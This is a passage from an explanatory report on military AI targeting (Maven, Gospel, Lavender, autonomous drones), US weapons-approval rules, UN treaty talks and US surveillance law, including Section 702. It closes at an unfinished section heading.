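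Part of this disagreement is about what "identifying a target" means. It can mean spotting a launcher in a photograph, which computer vision did years before Claude arrived, or reading forty intelligence reports and concluding that a certain building is a headquarters, which is the kind of work language models do well. An officer who asks a language model which of a thousand detections belong to the same missile unit, and acts on the answer, has let the model influence target selection even though it detected nothing. Defense One's main argument is that most of Maven is older than any language model. This shows that the military could have managed without Claude, but not how the military used it.

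The narrower accounts are more specific about which component does what, and they are probably right that Claude did not search the imagery. It probably summarised evidence and helped with priorities. No public source shows how many targets would have been different without Claude.

### Gospel and Lavender

The same issue is more serious with Israel's systems, because one of them reportedly picked out people. The Israeli magazine +972 described both systems, Gospel in November 2023 and Lavender in April 2024, relying on anonymous intelligence officers.

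Gospel proposes buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said earlier in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI system produced 100 in one day during the 2021 war. Officers told +972 that the supply of targets had once limited the bombing but no longer did.

Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known militants, and features such as changing phones often or sharing a chat group with a suspect raised the score. Officers chose the threshold above which a person became a target. At one stage Lavender marked 37,000 people, and a lower threshold would have increased that number.

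According to +972's sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 10% of them wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. The sources said those wrongly listed included police officers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. As a share of Gaza's population of about 2.2 million, 3,700 errors is under 0.2%, a rate that would look good in a screening test.

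At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 names would take 206 hours, which ten officers working twelve-hour shifts could finish in two days. At ten minutes each, it would take nearly 6,200 hours, and the same officers would need more than seven weeks with no days off. Sources said the officers mainly checked that the target was a man, since the militant groups had no women in their armed wings. That check would catch women whom the system had marked by mistake, but it would leave nearly all of the wrongly marked men on the list.

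The figure of 3,700 could be too high or too low. The army did not attack everyone on the list, and the sample may not have been typical. But the figure leaves out the people around each target. Officers told +972 that in the early weeks of the war they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians to hit one junior militant, who was often at home with his family.

The Israeli military denies most of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes a statement in which the military called its information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". The military also said that analysts must examine each target independently. Its statements are partly compatible with the officers'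 accounts, since software that cross-references intelligence and returns a score could be called a database, but they conflict directly on how carefully people checked the targets.

Later reporting has mostly supported the claim that AI helped to find people. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that Israel had used an AI tool for analysing phone calls to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. An airstrike in October 2023 killed him and, by Airwars' count, more than 125 civilians. The tool gave an approximate area, so part of the harm came from a decision to bomb without a precise location. The 10% and 20-second figures still rest on the original anonymous interviews.

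### Drones that finish an attack alone

AI like Maven's is also common in Ukraine. The country's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that software analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month and maps the targets it finds, according to Chatham House. But more of Ukraine's software now runs on the weapon itself, because of jamming.

A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera over a radio link. Jammers near the target cut that link, often in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is also flying low and losing its signal behind trees and buildings. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. A small computer on the drone then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link is lost.

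A person has still selected the target, so this is not a fully autonomous weapon. But once the link fails, nobody can call off the attack if a family walks into the street, or correct the tracker if it drifts from a truck to the car beside it.

Kateryna Bondar wrote in a March 2025 CSIS report that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the middle of those ranges, each hit takes between one and two drones instead of about seven. The figures don't come from a controlled test, and units may keep their better drones for easier targets or better pilots, so the real gain could be smaller. Tracking software also performs badly when the target is camouflaged or passes behind something.

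Drones with AI guidance were rare in 2024, when they made up about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought, or 0.5%. In 2025 the Pentagon paid for 33,000 guidance kits from Auterion, an American-German company, while Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones. Other suppliers sell similar modules, so the true share was higher than those two figures imply, but most of the supply was clearly still ordinary piloted drones. One reason is price, and another is that both armies found a simpler way to avoid jamming, by controlling the drone through a long fibre-optic cable.

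After its attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, Ukraine's security service said that drones that lost their signal had used AI to continue along a planned route towards aircraft that people had chosen beforehand. Parked bombers at a known airfield are among the easiest targets for an autonomous weapon.

Russia may have gone further. In the same month, Ukrainian military intelligence published its examination of a Russian drone called the V2U, which carries a powerful Nvidia computer module and, according to the agency, can search for and select targets on its own. That would make it a fully autonomous weapon, though the claim comes from Russia's enemy. The hardware is good evidence of what software the drone could run, but it is much harder to learn from wreckage how often the drone selects targets without a person, or how often it selects the right ones.

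### Whether reviewers catch the errors

The main safeguard in systems like Maven and Lavender is the person who approves the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Experiments give some idea of how well people make these decisions.

The study usually cited, published by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in 2024, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants practised identifying aircraft, then identified some on their own and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew the most. Training might therefore help, though a short course could leave people knowing just enough to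 rely on AI too much.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, tested the decision to kill more directly, also in 2024. People in a simulated drone task decided whether someone they had briefly seen was an enemy or a civilian, and then a robot gave a randomly chosen answer. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. This happened even though they had formed their own view before seeing the robot's answer, as is often suggested for human reviewers.

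A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, six cases to diagnose with the help of a language model. For half of the doctors, the model's advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. These doctors were free to ignore the advice, but they scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who got correct advice. Diagnosis differs from targeting, but these were trained people who faced no enemy and no 72-second deadline, and they still let many errors through.

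None of these experiments used targeting officers, who know the terrain and bear real responsibility, but who may also be tired and under pressure to keep up. The closest thing to field evidence comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Baker cites a study by John Fyfe, an American officer, of the air operations centre, where American and British officers led different shifts. The British officers had tighter rules and took longer to weigh the risks, and their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant harm to civilians. The shifts may also have handled different targets, so this doesn't prove that taking longer prevented mistakes. It does suggest that an army can choose to keep time for doubt, though the process will then look less efficient.

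### Could AI reduce civilian harm?

There is a reasonable case that AI could reduce harm to civilians. Software can compare every target with the no-strike list without the lapses in attention that people have. It can also detect that a building has a new wall and a separate entrance, or search business listings, which is why Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, where the military's records were out of date. If Cukor's analysts no longer spend 97% of their time collecting data, they could spend more time checking it. A guided drone that hits a vehicle does less damage than an artillery barrage aimed at the same road.

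Palantir now makes this argument. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's focus on civilian protection as preparation for a divided Washington. CSIS likewise writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives evidence only about speed and staffing.

The total number of mistakes depends heavily on what armies do with the time AI saves. If AI halves the number of mistakes per strike but armies carry out ten times as many strikes, total mistakes rise fivefold. In Iran and Gaza, militaries used at least some of the saved time to strike more. RUSI also points out that the United States had made deep cuts to the offices responsible for limiting civilian harm, so fewer people could use any extra time for that work.

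*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars analysis, is the most direct attempt to examine results. It covers Somalia, where US forces began using Maven's algorithms in December 2017. It found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that the system had reduced it. This seriously weakens the claim that AI has already made strikes safer. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the increase, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017.

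Shabibi also recounts a case in which Maven's role is unusually clear. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Barisha, Syria, the software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, who survived but lost an arm, says the vehicle was carrying three farm workers home. His two friends died. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians. If he is right, people wrongly decided that the vehicle was a threat, but a count of correctly identified objects would still record the detection as a success because the software did find a vehicle.

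To find out whether AI reduces harm, researchers would need to compare similar strikes made with and without it. They cannot do this for Iraq and Syria, because the number of strikes Maven's algorithms aided there is still classified.

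## Who approves an AI weapon, and under which rules

The United States has unusually detailed public rules on who may approve an AI weapon. Under these rules, a few senior Pentagon officials decide whether the military may build and use an autonomous weapon, and nobody outside the Pentagon has to agree. Congress pays for the weapon and receives some reports about it. Software that only proposes targets, such as Maven, doesn't need these officials' approval. International law limits how armies may use any weapon, but it leaves each government to check its own weapons.

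### From requirement to battlefield

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that searches enemy territory for missile launchers and attacks any it finds. The process usually starts with a requirement, a statement of what the military needs and why. A regional commander may raise the need, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, assesses it. Congress must then fund the drone through the annual defence budget, where the details of some programmes are classified.

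The army can now sign contracts for designs and prototypes. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires special permission for the drone's autonomy only when the army wants to begin formal development, by which time a company may already have built a working prototype. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve. They check that the design allows for human judgement, that the drone will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and that the army has a plan for testing it. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review.

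Engineers test the software, and the military tests the drone in realistic conditions, including against an opponent who tries to fool it. Lawyers then complete a full review. Before the army can field the drone, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the head of research.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. Its goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A single limit could hardly suit both a missile interceptor and a drone that searches for vehicles to attack, but the public cannot find out what level officials accepted for either.

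A weapon that the military buys as a finished product can skip formal development, and then needs only the review before fielding. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding. The Pentagon is also trying to speed up purchases. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems in July. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the slow approval of weapons that shoot down drones.

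### Which weapons need senior review

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the one used so far. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of tank does not count as a group under the directive. The imagined drone is autonomous because the army specified what it should look for and left it to find the individual launchers.

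The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review, with results roughly like these:

| System | How the directive treats it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked, even after losing contact | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Gun on a crewed ship that shoots down missiles while a sailor can stop it | Supervised defence against objects | No |
| Drone that jams radars on its own | Non-lethal and non-physical force against objects | No |
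| Drone that searches an area for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Gun that guards a base and fires at people on its own | Autonomous, aimed at people | Yes |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer | Not a weapon, or part of a semi-autonomous one | No |

The exemption for defensive weapons covers only those aimed at objects, so a gun that selects people as targets needs review even if a soldier supervises it. Exempt weapons can still kill people by mistake. In 2003 an American Patriot battery, a supervised air-defence system older than the directive, misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

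Many weapons can operate in more than one mode. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, criticises the Pentagon's definitions because existing weapons can fit several of them. The directive partly addresses this by requiring review for any weapon with an autonomous mode, unless another exemption applies. Commanders also need approval to modify an exempt weapon so that it works outside its exemption. But a software update may be enough to turn a drone that follows a marked truck into one that picks the truck itself, and that change is much harder to notice than a new gun.

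The service that wants the weapon first decides whether it is exempt. The service is supposed to document that decision, and it can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice. It must also judge whether a change to an approved weapon's software is substantial enough to need a new review. A service in a hurry has a reason to decide that it isn't, and the directive gives outsiders no chance to object.

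### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", including weapons that are exempt from senior review. Nobody has to approve each attack, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must be involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It quotes a US government paper from 2018, which called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons and situations.

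A commander could satisfy the requirement for the launcher drone by studying the area, limiting the search to half an hour and deciding that any launcher there is a lawful target. The drone could then attack without further human approval. Commanders need training because they can't sensibly make that decision without knowing how the drone behaves in bad weather or near lorries that look like launchers.

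NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". People usually take that phrase to mean that someone approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 directive doesn't contain it either. The official's statement is correct only if deciding to launch the weapon counts as being in the loop.

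### Why Maven doesn't need senior review

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and Maven carries no munitions. Maven and the aircraft it helps to direct could arguably form one weapon system, but that system would still be semi-autonomous. The definition includes software that finds, identifies and prioritises potential targets, provided that an operator controls which ones to attack. The combined system would have to pass the directive's tests, but would not need the senior officials' approval.

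An American version of Lavender would also escape senior review, because officers approved Lavender's targets, however briefly, and the directive sets no minimum time for a decision. Three senior officials would have to approve a drone that attacks one kind of tank in an empty desert, and do so twice, but none would have to approve software that proposes thousands of people as targets. If the review is meant to protect civilians, the software should get the stricter review.

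CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right, and changing the definition of an autonomous weapon to match. But Maven's data sources and models keep changing, and if the Pentagon's top officials had to review every change, they would either hold up urgent fixes or sign without reading. It might work better for them to review only software that proposes people or buildings as targets, and to ask how often it is wrong and how much time operators get to check its proposals.

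Other rules do apply to Maven, including the laws of war and the Pentagon's ordinary requirements for software. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders a new policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one and calls for a classified annex, so the public may not be able to read some of the rules on decision-support systems.

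### Waivers and missing records

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The directive doesn't define urgency or set an expiration date for waivers. A waiver seems to leave the testing and legal review in place, because other parts of the directive require them.

The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish its approvals, refusals or waivers. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the policy, a spokesperson told reporters that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or those that did had received waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revised directive kept the waiver and other loopholes from the old one.

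The public record has improved little since then. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) calls the Pentagon "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review has stopped a dangerous weapon, approved several, or rarely taken place.

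The Congressional Research Service lists laws that require the Pentagon to report to Congress, not the public, each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The laws also require it to notify Congress of any waiver.

### The overdue revision

The Pentagon did not change the directive in 2025. Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. No new version seems to be public as of early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it. The law requires it to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so committee members are more likely than the public to know whether it has made one.

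Senator Gallego, a Democrat and former marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order (Gallego, 2026). He warned that faster fielding or weaker testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. After such an incident, an allied country might close its bases or airspace to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong target. He asked Hegseth to answer several questions by 26 June, including whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

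Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification study and led the previous revision at the Pentagon, is less worried. He told Breaking Defense that Trump's memorandum contains more continuity than change and that policy should adapt to technology. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Soldiers don't want weapons that fail or attack them, which is a good reason to expect the military to test whether a drone works. But it gives less assurance about harm to foreign civilians, which commanders may not learn about.

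Horowitz thinks Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law. A Senate defence bill in June would have barred the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. The bill might extend the principle of human judgement to systems like Maven, but NOTUS noted that it didn't define what such judgement involves.

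### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a government to decide, before using a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Russia, China and Ukraine, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not.

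The United States reviews its weapons anyway, and began in 1974, before the protocol existed. Lawyers in the armed services do most of this work, and the Pentagon's general counsel helps coordinate it for weapons that need senior review. Britain gives the task to military lawyers at a defence research and doctrine centre. Sweden uses a delegation that includes experts from outside the armed forces. The protocol lets each government choose its reviewers, so the lawyers often work for the ministry that wants the weapon.

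The legal review of a rifle is fairly simple because its effects don't change much from one battlefield to another. An AI weapon that recognises launchers in the desert may confuse them with lorries in a city. Lawyers therefore need to know where the army will use the weapon and what tests in such places found. They can't review it properly with only an average accuracy figure. They may also need to repeat the review after the software changes.

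Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", a broader scope than the Pentagon directive's. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors respect for the laws of war, has long read the phrase broadly. On that reading, an army that starts choosing targets with software like Lavender has adopted a new means or method of warfare and must review it. Governments can dispute this reading, and no court automatically rules on it.

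The protocol doesn't require governments to publish their reviews, and few publish anything beyond a description of the procedure. By most estimates, about 20 states are known to have a regular procedure. Other states may review weapons without disclosing it, but a person injured by a weapon usually can't find out whether a lawyer ever examined it.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new headquarters to bring together the military's scattered work on drones and other unmanned weapons. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) describes its purpose as advancing autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services. Each service will set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

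A one-page memo of 30 November sets the timetable. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained it and reports these dates:

| Date | What the Pentagon plans to do |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the command's buying powers with Congress |
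| 7 January 2027 | Send the president its choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

Owen West, a former marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, wrote the memo. They run the project to set up the command and report directly to Hegseth. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. But they write that if Congress does not pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This suggests that Hegseth's team wants Congress's support but plans to go as far as it can without it. It is unclear how far that is, because the secretary can delegate only the powers he already has.

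The military services now mostly develop and buy weapons, while regional commanders use them. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", similar to those that let Special Operations Command buy equipment for its own forces. One headquarters could then define the need for an autonomous weapon, buy it, argue that it is urgent and help put it into use.

There are good reasons for this. Drone software can go out of date within months, and people who use a weapon often know best what is wrong with it. The plan also leaves in place the senior review, which the new command would still have to pass under the current directive. But the reviewers also answer to the defence secretary, who wants these weapons quickly. Vincent's milestones don't include testing or legal review. That might mean little in a one-page plan for creating a headquarters, and later documents should show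 how the command will handle both.

### What the laws of war require

The same basic laws apply to an autonomous weapon as to a rifle. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both rules are part of customary international law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as law, so they also bind states that never joined the 1977 protocol.

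Suppose a commander sends the drone to spend 40 minutes searching ten kilometres of road for launchers. Distinction depends partly on whether its software can tell a launcher from a water tanker. Proportionality is harder, because it depends on who is nearby and how much destroying that launcher matters. The road may be empty when the drone takes off and full of refugees half an hour later. If the drone can't recognise this and stop, the commander has to judge proportionality for the whole 40 minutes in advance. A shorter search over a smaller area makes that judgement more reliable.

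*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) warns against "phantom concerns" based on misunderstandings of the technology, and notes that the usual definition of autonomous weapons includes weapons that armies have had for decades. Autonomy doesn't make a weapon unlawful, and a missile interceptor over open sea may pose little danger to civilians. But the older systems mostly defend a ship or base against fast objects, so they provide little evidence about weapons that search a town for vehicles or people.

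### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

In 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. The convention restricts particular weapons, and its 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before they were in wide use. Meetings began in Geneva in 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

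The experts' draft text would prohibit weapons that armies cannot use in line with the laws of war, and put conditions on the rest, such as limits on targets, duration and area. It describes the human role as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise between the American preference for "judgment" and other states' demand for "meaningful human control". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published an argument that "meaningful" is too vague and contentious and should be replaced with "mindful". A new adjective would probably not help much, since a time limit of 30 minutes is easier to check than either word.

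On 21 November 2026 the convention's members agreed to work on new rules within two years, but did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The News International's *Killer robots* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that around 100 countries favour binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among those opposed. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations on a treaty.

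According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the attempt to get a mandate for a binding treaty failed. The conference instead adopted weaker wording that asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, which is why some headlines called the outcome an agreement and others a collapse. Consensus means that all 128 members have to accept the result, so Russia can block it again.

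The main positions are these:

- **The United States** does not support a ban and opposes legally binding rules. It argues that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.
- **Russia** holds that existing law is enough and resists binding rules.
- **Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama** led the push to negotiate a treaty within a year. Many of their supporters would accept limits on most autonomous weapons instead of a complete ban.
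- **The Red Cross** wants binding rules that prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and any designed or used to attack people. It would allow others under strict limits on their targets, duration, area and supervision.

The November result came about partly because several of the states with the most to lose from limits were not ready to negotiate a definition, although most governments were. The Lieber Institute article attributes the lack of progress to poor technical knowledge and the absence of an agreed definition, which are also obstacles.

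Supporters of a treaty on AI weapons could negotiate it elsewhere, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and they would then not need Russia's consent. Such a treaty would not bind states that stayed out, but it might make the weapons harder to sell and to defend in public. Members may also leave when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to withdraw from the landmine ban because of the danger from Russia.

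### Who speaks for the people affected

Iraq, Ukraine and the State of Palestine all belong to the convention, so places where armies have used AI in targeting have government representatives in Geneva. But these governments' interests can differ from those of their civilians. For example, Ukraine needs drones that can resist jamming, and Ukrainians near the front may also need protection from drones that lose track of their targets.

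The Red Cross and campaign groups such as Human Rights Watch can bring evidence from war zones into the debate over AI weapons and press for limits that a government at war might avoid. They have no vote, and the people affected didn't elect them. Survivors helped win the landmine ban by describing their injuries to diplomats. Survivors of an AI-assisted strike would find that harder, because they often can't establish that AI was involved.

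The American approval process gives the people affected no representative. Before development, three officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". The military estimates the risk to civilians, and the lawyers who check the estimate also work for the military. The Pentagon could have independent specialists in civilian harm examine a weapon before approving it, without making the design public, but the current directive doesn't require this.

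## What law allows governments to collect and search in bulk

The US military needs approval from senior officials before it fields most autonomous weapons, but it needs no comparable approval to combine records it already holds into files on people. Most surveillance law controls how a government obtains information, for example by requiring police to get a judge's permission to tap a phone. Once an agency has the information, the rules mainly cover how long the agency may keep it and who may see it.

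This made more sense when agencies had to be selective because reading records took so many people. Suppose an agency buys a woman's phone location data, receives her tax file, photographs her number plate and reads her public posts, all lawfully. Software that joins these records could show that she visits a cancer clinic, worships at a mosque and is about to leave her job. In this example, the agency compiled the profile without a judge's approval because no law required it to seek one.

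American law puts a few limits on combining records. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts sharing between agencies, but an agency can avoid the restriction by announcing a "routine use" for the data. A 1988 amendment requires agencies to have a written agreement before they match certain databases by computer. It mainly covers checks on benefits, debts and the federal payroll, and it exempts foreign counter-intelligence.

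### The Fourth Amendment after Carpenter and Chatrie

The Fourth Amendment usually requires police to get a warrant before they search for evidence of a crime. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect bank records or dialled phone numbers, because customers had voluntarily given them to a company. Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine. Applied strictly, it would leave almost everything people do on a phone unprotected.

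In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine to phone location records. Police had used phone companies' records to trace a suspect's movements, and the Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search under the Fourth Amendment. It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained phone location records from Google. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police without a suspect got a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres of the bank during the hour around the crime. Google first supplied records without names, then two hours of movements for a shorter list of phones, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that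 two hours of movements reveal little and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service. The Court rejected both arguments, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

*Chatrie* strongly protects phone location, but its reasoning may not help much against data fusion. *Carpenter* relied partly on how much a person's movements over a week reveal when combined. In *Chatrie* the Court held that the amount of location data does not matter, which protects even a short record. Neither ruling establishes whether the Fourth Amendment applies when an agency combines many records that it does not protect individually.

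Number-plate readers are one case where it is uncertain whether the government needs a warrant. The Court distinguished *Chatrie* from a 1983 ruling that let police follow a car with a radio beeper, partly because that car was on public roads. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that it is illogical to protect people's movements inside a church but let the government track everyone who enters and leaves. That is a good argument for requiring a warrant for mass plate tracking, but the 1983 ruling still stands, and a court could use it to uphold a system like Border Patrol's.

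### How Section 702 collects and searches messages

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the American government target people abroad and collect their messages from American companies without a court order for each person. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask a special court once a year to approve the kinds of intelligence they want and the rules for handling it. The approved subjects are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking.

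Analysts at the NSA and the FBI then choose phone numbers and email addresses, and the companies must hand over the messages. Each target must be a foreigner. The government must reasonably believe that the target is abroad and expect them to have, send or receive useful intelligence. It need not suspect them of wrongdoing, so a foreign official who knows about a trade negotiation could qualify.

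Section 702 had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. ODNI writes that the law does not permit bulk collection, which is correct in the agencies' sense of the term because analysts select every target. However, if each target exchanged messages with 20 different people, the databases could hold messages from about seven million people whom nobody had selected. Agencies call this incidental collection. Some of those people would be Americans, which here means citizens and permanent residents.

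Agencies may search the collected messages for an American's name or phone number without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. An FBI employee must write down a reason for the search and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. Since 2024 the law has also barred the FBI, with narrow exceptions, from running searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. The Justice Department audits all of the FBI's searches for Americans.

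*FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives 119,383 such searches in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The first large fall came before Congress wrote the stricter approval rules into law in April 2024, and the figures suggest that internal controls can reduce searching considerably. The figures are less informative about AI, because they count only search terms that concern an American. An analyst might ask a language model to read thousands of messages about a port and summarise who was involved, without entering anyone's name. It is unclear whether the statistics would count that as a search for the Americans in the summary.

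Supporters of a warrant requirement argue that the FBI would need a court order to get an American's messages directly, and should not avoid this by finding them in a foreigner's mailbox. Opponents reply that the government has already collected the messages lawfully, and that agents often search before they have enough evidence for a warrant, for example to identify victims of foreign hackers. An exception for victims could answer part of that objection. A warrant requirement failed in the House of Representatives in April 2024 on a 212–212 vote.

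### The lapse of 2026

The same dispute prevented a long-term renewal in 2026. The Trump administration wanted an 18-month extension without changes, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*, but on 18 April it got only ten days. Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026) reports that the House then voted 235–191 for a three-year extension. The Senate did not agree in time, and Congress passed another short extension, to 12 June.

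Negotiators seemed to be moving towards a three-year deal to renew Section 702 with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law while Pulte was Trump's choice. The House's last attempt to renew it failed 198–218, with 19 Republicans opposed (DeCamp, 2026, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*). Section 702 lapsed the next day.

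The surveillance continued because existing court approvals and orders to companies remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court last gave its approval on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center. Yahoo challenged a similar rule in 2008 by refusing to comply after an earlier law lapsed, but the court ruled against it. A company that refuses now risks a fine of $250,000 a day.

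If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many current targets would probably not meet that test. The administration told Congress that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. The agencies evidently use it heavily, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the information they could get in other ways.

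*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to add the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants to finish before then because he expects "a very different 702" afterwards. More than 25 civil society groups oppose the plan and want warrants to be required for searches about Americans. The matter was still unsettled on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

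### Executive Order 12333

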